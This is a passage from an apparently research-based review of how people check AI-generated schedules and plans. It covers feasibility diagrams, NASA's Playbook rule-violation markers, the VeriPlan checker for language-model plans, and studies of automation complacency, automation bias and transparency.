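A more basic problem is that matching aims to increase acceptance, which is useful only if the advice is sound. If matching makes people more willing to accept any advice, it shifts their criterion without changing their ability to detect errors. It could even hide errors. For example, a reviewer who always schedules the laboratory from 9:00 would be reassured to see the same start time in the AI system's schedule, even though starting at 9:00 makes the last scan run past closing time.

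Another reply is that people use the extra information to understand the situation better. Van Paassen and colleagues report that pilots with an ecological display seldom acted on it immediately. They used it to study the conflict and how it might develop, and they preferred it to displays that only gave commands. As with other displays, preference is weak evidence that people caught more errors.

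### Whether novices learn from the diagram

Using the diagram for a while might make a person better at judging traffic without it. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019, *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*) taught 16 aerospace students standard rules for resolving conflicts, such as sending the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half of them also saw the diagram, which shows that the reason for that rule is the greater free space on that side. Two days later, after a short review, the students practised and then took a test, both without the diagram. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group.

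The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised and resolved conflicts. But students who had trained with the diagram sent aircraft on significantly shorter detours in four of the five types of conflict. They also talked more about wider goals, such as keeping aircraft close to their routes, although no separate analyst checked how the researchers classified these comments.

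In one test, a third aircraft made the standard rule unsuitable. Three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it. That difference is too small to rely on, but it is consistent with the idea that a reviewer who knows why a rule works should be better at noticing when it doesn't apply.

A larger experiment tested novices while they still had the display. *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts’ and Novices’ Decision-Making* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022) presents two new ecological displays that also show altitude and rates of climb. The researchers recruited 45 students and excluded seven, mainly for being unusually slow. They gave each of the other 38 one of the new displays and a simplified conventional one.

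| | First new display | Conventional | Second new display | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median errors on ten questions | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Median time for all ten | 289 seconds | 457 seconds | 265 seconds | 498 seconds |

All these differences between the new and conventional displays were statistically significant. However, students generally found it easier to understand from the conventional display how two aircraft were approaching each other.

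The students then resolved conflicts in simulated traffic, and were faster with the new displays. With the conventional display, 12 of them tried to move on before resolving the least urgent conflict. Only one student tried to leave any conflict unresolved with a new display. This result is more relevant to plan review than the times are, because it concerns overlooking a problem. But both kinds of display identified the conflicts for the students, who produced their own solutions and never had to judge whether someone else's was sound.

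### A feasibility map for the laboratory

A similar picture of the laboratory schedule needs two quantities that the reviewer can change. These could be the start times of batch 2's spin and scan, with every other job left where the AI system put it.

| Scan of batch 2 starts | Spin starts at 10:30 | Spin starts at 11:00 | Spin starts at 11:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Centrifuge and scanner in use | Scanner in use, batch not ready | Scanner in use, batch not ready |
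| 12:00 | Centrifuge in use (the AI system's schedule) | Allowed | Batch not ready |
| 12:30 | Centrifuge in use | Allowed | Allowed |

The AI system's schedule is in a blocked cell, and the cell to its right is allowed. A violation marker on the original chart would show the centrifuge clash but not where else the job could go.

If someone has entered the scanner room's 12:30 closing time, the last scan has to start by 11:30. That rules out the two lower rows, and the top row has no allowed cell. The reviewer can see that changing these two times alone won't fix the schedule, but the table doesn't show what would.

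Plotting the start of the last scan against the start of preparation would show the reviewer that starting preparation at 8:30 solves the problem. The last scan can't begin until three hours after preparation starts, and it can't begin after 11:30. On the plot, those two limits would meet where preparation starts at 8:30. Van Paassen and colleagues had a similar experience with aircraft, and warn that finding the right coordinates may take several attempts.

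If nobody has entered the closing time, both pictures will show a schedule that ends at 13:00 as allowed.

### Why open-ended plans are hard to draw

The solution space diagram works because two numbers describe an instruction to an aircraft, and geometry determines the result of each pair. The laboratory schedule has six start times, plus the choice of who does each job. A two-dimensional diagram can vary only two of these while the rest stay fixed, so it may show no feasible option even when one exists. Neither of the laboratory pictures would show that preparing the two batches separately solves the problem.

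Even a single aircraft has too many options to draw if the pilot can change heading and speed at any time. Van Paassen and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that the pilot banks at the customary 25 to 30 degrees when turning. For planning further ahead, they describe a map of where a controller could add a waypoint, a point on the route, and still have the aircraft arrive on time. The map can't also show the effects of changing speed along that route, so the controller has to try different speeds and watch how the safe area changes. Designers could make similar assumptions for routine schedules, such as hospital rosters with fixed shifts.

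Feasible options are much harder to display for open-ended tasks. If an AI agent proposes a plan for repairing a large program or reviewing the research on a drug, nobody can list all the alternatives or place them along two axes. No formula determines which of them would succeed, and whether the result is acceptable depends partly on what people want from it. Ecological interface design developed around physical systems, where causes and effects are easier to specify. In *The ecological approach to interface design*, Wong, Sallis and O'Hare consider how to apply the abstraction hierarchy to "intentional domains", where people's purposes shape the work.

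The means-ends links may be more useful for such plans than a map of options, because they don't require axes. Each step of the plan could be labeled with the goal it serves and what it depends on. A reviewer could then look for a step that serves no goal, or a goal that no step serves, without seeing every other plan the agent might have proposed.

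## Displays that mark rule violations in schedules

A violation marker is simpler than a feasibility diagram because it shows only where the current plan breaks a rule. A feasibility diagram shows which plans are feasible, and it may be impossible to draw for open-ended plans. Markers don't need axes, so they work on schedules with hundreds of jobs.

A checker, the program that places the markers, works in three steps:

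1. Someone encodes each constraint, usually by attaching it to a job. For example, the scan of batch 2 can't start until its spin has ended.
2. After every edit, the program tests the constraints again.
3. If a test fails, the program highlights the jobs involved and may name the broken rule.

On Ana and Ben's original schedule, the checker would make these comparisons:

| Rule | Times the checker compares | Result |
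|---|---|---|
| Ana does one job at a time | 9:00–10:00, 10:00–11:00, 11:00–12:00 | Pass |
| Ben does one job at a time | 9:30–10:30, 10:30–11:30, 12:00–13:00 | Pass |
| The centrifuge does one job at a time | 10:00–11:00, 10:30–11:30 | **Fail** |
| The scanner does one job at a time | 9:30–10:30, 11:00–12:00, 12:00–13:00 | Pass |
| Batch 1 follows the right order | Prepared by 10:00, spun by 11:00, scanned from 11:00 | Pass |
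| Batch 2 follows the right order | Prepared by 10:00, spun by 11:30, scanned from 12:00 | Pass |
| Calibration comes before scanning | Calibrated by 10:30, first scan at 11:00 | Pass |
| The scanner room closes at 12:30 | None, because nobody has entered this rule | No test |

The display marks both spins in red, and moving batch 2's spin to 11:00 clears the marks. The last scan ends after the room closes, but the display shows no warning because nobody wrote a test for closing time. Users can't tell from the display whether an unmarked job passed every test or was never tested.

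### Violation markers in NASA's Playbook

The best-documented display of this kind is Playbook, a scheduling tool that NASA has developed for more than a decade. Professional planners on the ground now schedule astronauts' days to within five minutes. NASA wants crews far from Earth to be able to change their own schedules, because they will have to wait too long for replies from mission control.

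Zheng, Shelat and Marquez (2023), in *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning*, describe Playbook, a tool that gives each crew member a row on a timeline. When an activity breaks a rule, red warnings appear on the activity, at its start time, in a side panel and in a tray that lists every violation, with an explanation in plain language. Playbook can also show dark grey "No-Go Zones" on the timeline where a chosen activity would break at least one of its rules. Where possible, it suggests a fix that the user can apply with one click.

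In NASA's studies of Playbook, participants built or repaired schedules. The studies show which rules people struggle with when they have a checker's help, and what people do when a marker isn't enough. They can't provide hit rates or false-alarm rates for reviewers, because the participants did not review schedules from an AI system.

### Which rules novices find hard

In *Towards a Characterization of Scheduling Task Complexity*, Karasinski, Bresina and colleagues report an experiment with 31 people who were not professional planners. One group filled the gaps in a partly empty timeline, while the other had to fit new high-priority activities into a full one. Each person solved one problem without constraints and eight with them. The eight covered four types of constraint, each applied to either a third or two-thirds of the activities. Activities that broke a rule got a red outline.

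The researchers calculated a difficulty score from the time taken, the violations made along the way, the workload and the quality of the finished schedule, with higher scores for harder problems. The table gives the scores for problems with two-thirds of the activities constrained.

| Type of constraint | Example | Filling gaps | Changing a full schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time range | Must fall between 9:00 and 10:30 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
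| Shared equipment | Two activities need the same treadmill | 0.26 | 1.13 |
| Order | A must come before B | 0.11 | −0.31 |
| Available resource | Needs a communication link | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| None | | −0.41 | −0.48 |

Adding constraints generally made people slower and led to more violations. *Human Performance of Novice Schedulers for Complex Spaceflight Operations Timelines* (Marquez, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) suggests that novices may still manage a small number of constraints. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez and Karasinski, 2022) reports that time ranges took much longer to resolve than other constraints, and that shared equipment led to more violations.

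Playbook's layout may explain the trouble with equipment. It gives each person a row, so two people who need the same treadmill at the same time appear in different rows, as Ana and Ben's centrifuge jobs did. A red outline marks the clash only after someone has placed the activity, so it doesn't help them choose a free time. Everyone in the experiment used the same layout, so this explanation is untested.

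In an earlier study, *Evaluation of Self-Scheduling Exercises Completed by Analog Crewmembers*, Gale, Yashar and colleagues (2021) counted the violations that people left in finished schedules. The schedules came from 2016 exercises in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat in Houston where volunteers live as if on a space mission. Sixteen crew members worked on schedules with 81 to 138 constraints each, sometimes alone and sometimes as a team. They were told to leave no violations.

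The average number of errors left was between 4.0 and 6.6 in the three exercises that people did alone, and between 3.9 and 6.5 in the three that they did as a team. These figures are rough because records are missing for about a fifth of the individual attempts and for two of the four missions' team exercises, and because the paper's overall averages don't match its figures for each exercise. Across 20 individual attempts, there was almost no correlation (−0.05) between how difficult people found the exercise and how many errors remained.

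Playbook held only some of the rules in these exercises. The others were in a separate document, and breaking one of them produced no red border. The exercises came close to testing how people handle both kinds of rule side by side, but the researchers counted all violations together, so the results don't show whether people ignored red borders or missed the violations that had none.

### A chain of violations on the space station

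In *Lessons Learned from International Space Station Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test*, Marquez, Hillenius and colleagues describe five sessions in which one astronaut on the station tried Playbook between December 2016 and July 2017. The sessions became more demanding. In the first, the astronaut scheduled an imaginary day. In the last two, she scheduled a whole working day, which planners on the ground reviewed before she carried it out.

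The astronaut could not produce a schedule without violations in the fourth session. One activity appeared to break a rule wherever she put it. The software tests each new position for one activity while leaving the others where they are, so it doesn't show solutions that require moving several activities. When those are the only solutions, the whole timeline becomes a No-Go Zone. In the fifth session, she produced a schedule with no violations.

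The laboratory schedule can reach the same dead end. After the reviewer has moved batch 2's spin to 11:00, someone enters the closing time, and the last scan turns red. The scan can't start until the spin ends at 12:00, but it would have to start by 11:30 to meet the closing time, so every possible start time is a No-Go Zone. Starting the morning at 8:30 would still work, but it requires moving five of the six jobs half an hour earlier, beginning with the preparation, which has no marker.

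According to Zheng and colleagues, the astronaut also said she couldn't resolve the conflict partly because she didn't understand why the constraints existed. Playbook did not describe the constraints in detail at the time. Knowing the reason for a constraint can help a reviewer find a remedy that the rule alone wouldn't suggest. For example, a reviewer who sees only "This scan can't start after 11:30" has to move the scan, but one who knows that the room closes at 12:30 could ask someone to keep it open.

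NASA's developers have since added explanations, suggested fixes, and a way to move linked activities together. Crews in later simulated missions produced schedules without violations. The original failure involved one astronaut in one session, so it shows that a marker can leave a competent person stuck, but not how often this happens.

### No-Go Zones in simulated missions

NASA tested the added aids in HERA's Campaign 6, a series of four 45-day missions with four crew members each. *Promoting Crew Autonomy in a Human Spaceflight Earth Analog Mission through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, Shelat and Karasinski, 2022) describes the design. Each of the 16 crew members scheduled one day for the whole crew. All of them had red violation markers, and the eight in the last two missions also had No-Go Zones and suggested fixes.

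In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025), people with the aids finished 20% faster and made 33% fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant. The days varied a lot in how many activities and constraints they had, and the missions with aids always came after those without. The two aids were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. Because everyone had the red markers, the trial doesn't show how much the markers helped.

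Campaign 7 reversed the order, giving the aids to the first two missions. *Multidimensional Usability Assessment in Spaceflight Analog Missions*, by Shelat, Homer and colleagues, combined questionnaires from both campaigns, covering 16 people with the aids and 16 without.

| Rating | With aids | Without aids | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (−3 to 3) | 2.28 | 1.78 | 0.033 |
| Dependability (−3 to 3) | 2.34 | 1.73 | 0.018 |
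| Overall usability (0 to 100) | 88.4 | 81.6 | 0.090 |

Only two of the seven ratings, efficiency and dependability, differed significantly, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons. The ratings also measure opinion, so a tool that tests only some of the rules may seem more dependable than it is.

### What people lose when the interface remembers the rules

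No-Go Zones and violation markers save people from remembering rules. Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues ran experiments in the 2000s to test whether this kind of help has drawbacks. In one, people moved coloured balls between boxes under rules about which combinations were allowed. One version of the program greyed out the buttons for illegal moves, while the other required people to remember the rules and work out which moves were legal.

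People who had to remember the puzzle's rules planned further ahead, made fewer unnecessary moves, and coped better with an interruption. When the participants returned to the puzzle eight months later, those who had first learned it without greyed-out buttons solved it faster.

*The Paradox of the Assisted User* (2006), by van Nimwegen, Burgos and colleagues, reports a similar result with a task much closer to scheduling. People used a program to plan a conference, with or without on-screen help in following the constraints. Those without help planned more and found smarter solutions.

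These results seem to conflict with Zhang and Norman's finding that the Tower of Hanoi is easier when the objects enforce the rules. The two sets of experiments may have measured different effects of enforcing rules. Greying out a button spares people from checking whether a move is legal, but it may also encourage them to choose from the available moves without thinking about where each one leads. Zhang and Norman's coffee cups enforced the rules too, but they also suggested a good strategy, which a greyed-out button doesn't.

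The experiments make it plausible that reviewers would look less carefully at a plan because software marks its violations, but they provide only indirect evidence. Like the Tower of Hanoi players, participants were constructing solutions, not looking for faults in someone else's. The software also encoded every rule, so the experiments could not test whether people overlook rules that software leaves out.

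A greyed-out button prevents an illegal move, so the person may never think about the rule behind it. A red marker flags an existing error, which gives the reviewer a reason to examine that part of the plan. No-Go Zones are more like greyed-out buttons, so van Nimwegen's results give more reason for caution about them than about markers.

As with the coffee cups, people who rely on displays that mark violations may not learn the rules. This could matter little for the laboratory's closing time, because people can't work out when the scanner room closes from knowing how the centrifuge works. Research on automation complacency offers more direct evidence about whether people check less when a system usually catches errors.

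### VeriPlan and rules in everyday language

Playbook depends on expert planners to encode its constraints. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, tried to let ordinary users do this themselves. A user describes a task, and the language model GPT-4 writes a plan. Meanwhile, other parts of the system turn the user's requirements into tests:

1. A language model extracts rules from the request and translates them into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.
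2. The system translates each rule back into English. The user ticks the correct ones and can ask for new translations of the others.
3. The user sets a slider for each rule to show how strictly it should apply.
4. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, tests the plan against the rules.
5. The user sees which rules the plan broke. The language model gets the same list and tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

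Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic. **G** means that something is always true, **F** that it will be true at some point, and **U** that one thing stays true until another happens. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", two of the laboratory's rules become:

G ¬(spinning batch 1 ∧ spinning batch 2)

(¬scanning) U calibrated

The first formula means that the two spins never happen at the same time, and the second means that nobody scans until the scanner is calibrated. A translation can contain errors that are hard to see. For example, VeriPlan's own template for a dinner party at 6:00 on Wednesday would also accept a party on Thursday.

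Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions on two of three tasks: planning a week, cooking a dinner, and escorting patients through a hospital. They rated each version on seven-point scales. The table lists the p-values for comparisons in which the full system scored significantly higher.

| Rating | Compared with no sliders | Compared with no control over the rules | Compared with the language model alone |
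|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the output | Not significant | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Usefulness | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Satisfaction | Not significant | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Five of the 12 participants gave up on the version that kept the checker but didn't let people confirm or correct its rules. They stopped after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct them. One explained that they would have to double-check every solution anyway. These participants knew that the rules were wrong, but a reviewer who can't see the rules might trust the result.

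The study did not count how many faulty plans people accepted or how many errors they found. Eight participants described checking the language model's plans by hand as a burden, and one said they might have accepted a wrong answer if they had been paying less attention. These comments are consistent with the idea that a checker would help, but only an experiment with known errors could show that it does.

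The strictness sliders make it harder to interpret the absence of a warning. VeriPlan tests only a sample of the rules each time, and rules with a lower strictness setting are less likely to be included. If a plan breaks a rule that the user has set to 50%, VeriPlan may skip that rule and show no warning. Four participants said they couldn't tell what the percentages did.

### If software can mark a violation, it can often fix it

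One objection to this work on markers is that if a program can test every encoded rule, it can often find a schedule that satisfies them all. A reviewer would then never see a violation, and a display to mark one would be unnecessary.

For many encoded constraints, the objection is right. Playbook already offers one-click fixes, and VeriPlan sends violations back to the language model. A solver would move batch 2's spin to 11:00 before anyone saw the centrifuge overlap, so asking a person to find it by eye would waste their time. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Constraint-Optimization Scheduler to Optimize On-Call Schedule Equity* describes a hospital training programme for children's doctors in which senior trainees enter the rules and preferences and a solver searches for the month's schedule.

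Automatic repair can't fix violations of rules that the software doesn't have. It may make them harder to notice, because a reviewer looking at a chart with no red on it has no particular place to start. NASA's planners don't encode every constraint on the space station, and the organisations involved must approve each change before it reaches the crew. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership*, senior trainees used ChatGPT and an AI coding tool to build a program that drafts hospital schedules, but people still reviewed the drafts before using them.

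Repair is also impossible when the rules conflict. With a 12:30 closing time, a 9:00 start and both batches prepared together, no laboratory schedule satisfies every rule. A solver can prove this and look for small sets of rules that can't all hold. Here it would find two. Both contain the start time, the closing time, the job durations and the order of the steps. One also contains the limit of one batch in the centrifuge, and the other contains the same limit for the scanner.

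Displaying these two sets would be more useful than outlining the last scan in red. The start and closing times are in both sets, so changing either time by half an hour solves the whole problem. The software can compute all this, but it can't determine whether Ana would be willing to come in at 8:30 or whether the building manager would mind staying late.

People sometimes relax a rule when they don't need to. In VeriPlan's hospital task, a counsellor has to take three relatives, A, B and C, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. B can't be left alone with either A or C. In the paper's worked example, the language model fails several times, so the user relaxes the one-at-a-time rule, which is a hospital safety rule.

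The counsellor can satisfy every rule by taking B across and returning alone, then taking A across and bringing B back, then taking C across and returning alone, and finally taking B across again. One participant was surprised to learn from the system's suggestions that people could go back to the waiting room.

The checker had shown only that the plans it tested were bad, not that no good plan exists. A newer language model would probably solve this puzzle at once, but the same mistake is possible with any problem too hard for the planner. Before reviewers drop a rule, they need to know whether the software has proved that the rules conflict or has failed to find a plan.

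People may want to change a schedule even when it breaks no rules. *Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) gives preliminary figures from HERA's Campaign 6, in which crews rescheduled about one in four of the activities they were free to move. About half of the changes to start times were 30 minutes or less. Some edits recorded when an activity had actually happened, while others changed upcoming activities. A checker has nothing to mark in a schedule that breaks no rules unless someone has given it the crew's preferences.

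## Automation complacency and automation bias in plan review

A reviewer who approves the laboratory's schedule every week and never sees the software mark anything in red will probably start approving it faster. That is reasonable if the software is reliable enough. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability justifies. Automation bias means relying on the system's recommendation instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself.

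### Four ways to approve the same flawed schedule

Suppose the reviewer approves Ana and Ben's original schedule, with both batches in the centrifuge at 10:30. This is overreliance, because the reviewer has accepted AI output that is wrong, but it could have happened in several ways:

- **Complacency:** The last few schedules were fine, so the reviewer only glances at this one, although the system makes enough mistakes to justify a proper look.
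- **Automation bias:** The reviewer wonders whether the centrifuge is free at 10:30, and assumes it must be because the AI system booked it.
- **Justified trust:** The system is wrong so rarely, or a clash would cost so little, that checking would take more time than it saves. This time the reviewer was unlucky.
- **Inability:** The reviewer studies the chart with a row per person and doesn't see the overlap.

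Each cause needs a different remedy, but neither the approval nor the reviewer's sensitivity score (d′) shows which one was at work. A reviewer who barely reads the plans has little evidence to go on, so their d′ falls just as it would if they read every line but couldn't see the errors. Researchers can learn more by recording what reviewers look at, or by having them check similar plans with no other tasks.

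Telling complacency from justified trust also requires a standard for how much checking a plan deserves.

### How much checking is worthwhile

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues explained overreliance as the result of people weighing the costs and benefits of checking. One way to write this down is that a reviewer checks a plan when

p × L × g > C

where p is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the plan is flawed, L is the loss if the flaw gets through, g is how much checking raises the chance of catching it, and C is the cost of the check.

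Suppose a flawed plan wastes 60 minutes and checking raises the chance of catching the flaw by 0.7. If 5% of plans are flawed, it is worth spending up to 0.05 × 60 × 0.7 = 2.1 minutes on a check. If 1% are flawed, the limit is 25 seconds. A reviewer who spends 25 seconds on each plan because they believe the rate is 1% is showing justified trust if they are right, but complacency if the true rate is 5%.

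Reviewers have trouble learning how often plans are flawed. If 5% of plans are flawed, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 will all be sound. A reviewer may also never hear about the errors they missed, which makes the system look better than it is.

The loss can also differ from person to person. If Ana and Ben lose the hour and the reviewer loses nothing, the reviewer may check too little even if they estimate the error rate perfectly.

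The inequality leaves out false alarms. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the sound plans they check, and each mistake takes five minutes to sort out. False alarms then add about half a minute to the average time spent per check. When 5% of plans are flawed, a check is still worthwhile if it takes less than about 1.6 minutes. When 1% are flawed, false alarms waste more time than caught errors save, so checking isn't worthwhile even if the check itself takes no time.

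### Why rare errors make most rejections wrong

False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. If the earlier reviewer, with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, checked 1,000 plans of which 2% were flawed, they would on average flag 14 of the 20 flawed plans and 98 of the 980 sound ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed plans | 14 | 6 |
| 980 sound plans | 98 | 882 |

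Only 14 of the 112 rejections are right. Colleagues who see seven mistaken objections for every good one may stop taking the reviewer's objections seriously, and the reviewer may raise fewer.

Rejecting fewer plans can even be the best policy. The formula for the optimal threshold gives a β* of 49 if correct judgments of flawed and sound plans matter equally. A reviewer of the same sensitivity who used that threshold would catch about two of the 20 flawed plans and wrongly reject about one sound one. Keeping the present cutoff makes sense only if judging flawed plans correctly matters about 25 times as much.

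A low hit rate for rare errors therefore doesn't prove complacency. Reviewers need a higher d′ to catch more of these errors without also rejecting more sound plans.

### Attention that drifts without a decision

People can stop noticing failures without choosing to, whereas the cost-benefit account treats checking as a choice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well the participants noticed those.

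For some participants, the software detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose software varied.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. An inability to detect failures is therefore unlikely to explain why people missed more of them when they had other work to do and the software's reliability stayed constant. But detection rates don't show where people were looking, so we can't tell from them exactly how attention changed.

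An error in a plan also differs from a malfunction in a simulator because the plan stays on the screen and the reviewer can come back to it. The closest match is probably a reviewer who approves a stream of AI-generated plans while doing their own work. A reviewer with a single plan and nothing else to do is more like the people who only monitored.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. It leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following bad advice. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central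 to both.

These conclusions suggest that warnings and lectures are poor remedies, but other remedies may still work. The 1993 participants did better when the software's reliability changed, without being told to be careful. Mixing plans with known flaws into a reviewer's queue might have a similar effect, though reviewing them would take time.

### Pilots who looked at other routes and still chose badly

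Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran the closest early test on plans. Thirty airline pilots each had to decide how to change four flights because of storms. All of them could sketch a route on a map, and the computer would fill in details such as fuel and arrival time. The three groups of ten differed in how else the computer helped:

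- One group could only sketch.
- Another could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The last had all these tools, but also saw a route from the computer as soon as each case began.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first suggestion was poor because it led east between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. The computer had treated the weather forecast as certain, which is a hidden assumption in the sense used earlier. Its suggestion for the other flight in the table, from Portland, was reasonable.

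| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Route on request | Route shown automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| San Antonio: worked out routes on both sides of the storms | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Portland: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Portland: worked out more than one route | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the San Antonio route also explored a different kind of route in detail, so at least three of the four who accepted the bad suggestion must have looked at an alternative. Layton and colleagues say that "overreliance" is too shallow a label for this behavior.

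Several pilots in that group sketched a western route or had the computer find one, then rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. With no other option in mind, they went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was for the storms on either side. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots did search for information, so their error was in how they weighed it.

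The Portland flight shows how drawing a route can lead people to check it. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg, including whether to turn south or stay north. They zoomed in to decide, saw how close the southern leg came to the storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Six of the ten then chose a more cautious route. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

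Having people do the planning themselves also has drawbacks. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds that three of them hadn't looked up. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion took the better northern route. On the San Antonio flight, one pilot who could only sketch chose the same poor eastern route unprompted, and another chose a route that used 24% more fuel than the western one.

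These counts are small, and a difference as large as four pilots against one would arise by chance about 30% of the time, according to a standard exact test. The groups differed more clearly in how many alternatives they explored on that flight and in which route they chose on the Portland flight.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about timing than about help in general. The pilots who had to ask for a route accepted the poor one almost as often as those who saw it immediately, but some of them asked after only a brief look at the weather, so their suggestion came early too. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) report results from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers and conclude that a suggestion early in someone's assessment can change how they understand the situation and judge the alternatives, and can strongly influence them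 towards a poor decision.

To remedy this, Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also suggest dimming every leg with more than light turbulence, which has the drawbacks already described for greyed-out options. They warn that people might fixate on the routes the computer offers and miss a better one. In the laboratory, the software could show two repaired schedules, one that starts early and one that needs the scanner room to stay open late. The reviewer would then have to think about when the room closes.

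### Showing why the software recommends a plan

The pilots knew what the computer recommended but not that it hadn't accounted for the uncertainty in the forecast. Greater transparency, meaning more information about how the software reached its advice, might have shown them this. A widely used model divides transparency into three levels: the software's goal, its reasons for recommending a plan, and the predicted result of following the advice.

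Many of the experiments ask people to send uncrewed vehicles on missions. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues found that more transparency helped people use automated advice more accurately, without slowing them down or increasing their workload. A later experiment, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), gave 131 students 200 missions each. For each one, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles. The software recommended one and was right 75% of the time.

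The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Rain and other conditions could change these factors. In every mission, people saw how the software had weighted the three factors. In half the missions, they also saw which conditions it had taken into account and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. A person could compare the listed conditions with the symbols on the map.

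With the extra information, people were more accurate, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. In two earlier studies by Tatasciore and Loft's group, transparency improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but it helped them accept sound plans more than reject flawed ones. It also made them more inclined to agree with the software. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected fewer flawed plans and became worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

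The wider evidence is also mixed. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies have found no benefit. Reviewers whose main job is to stop bad plans should therefore look at how often people reject flawed plans, because overall accuracy can rise while that rate stays the same.

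Reliability may explain part of the variation. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the software was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice only when reliability was low. The researchers suggest that people may not have looked closely at the extra information when they expected the advice to be right. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because reading an explanation takes effort and helps less often when errors are rare.

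The 2024 experiment also tested whether confidence ratings helped people know when to be careful. About half the students saw each of the software's recommendations labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat" confident, they rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice and took longer. Overall they were no more accurate than students who saw no rating. The label seems to have changed how readily they accepted advice from one mission to the next without helping them see which plans were flawed.

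Asking people to check more carefully didn't work either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever their trust was inappropriate, some participants got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make them more accurate, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions, but greater transparency did. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people given a fixed amount.

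All of these missions were short choices between two options. Participants in the 2024 experiment could expect one recommendation in four to be wrong, so accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%. A reviewer who sees one flawed plan in 50 has much less reason to read the explanation.

### Plausible plans from language models

Language models can write a fluent plan whether or not it works, so a reader may find a flawed plan as convincing as a sound one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying by credit card. An agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

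Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes during execution, but it did not align their trust with how well the agent had done. He et al. think this may be because plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part also required more mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse for some tasks. Reviewers can introduce errors when they edit a sound plan.

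Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave participants a simpler task in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Thirty people judged plans for a two-gripper robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program and were always correct. The others came from the language model GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. Each person judged two plans from each of four sources.

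| Source of the plan | Average share judged correctly | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 88% | 6.27 |
| Language model | 76% | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 88% | No significant difference from the model alone |
| Language model with refinement | 69% | 4.45 |

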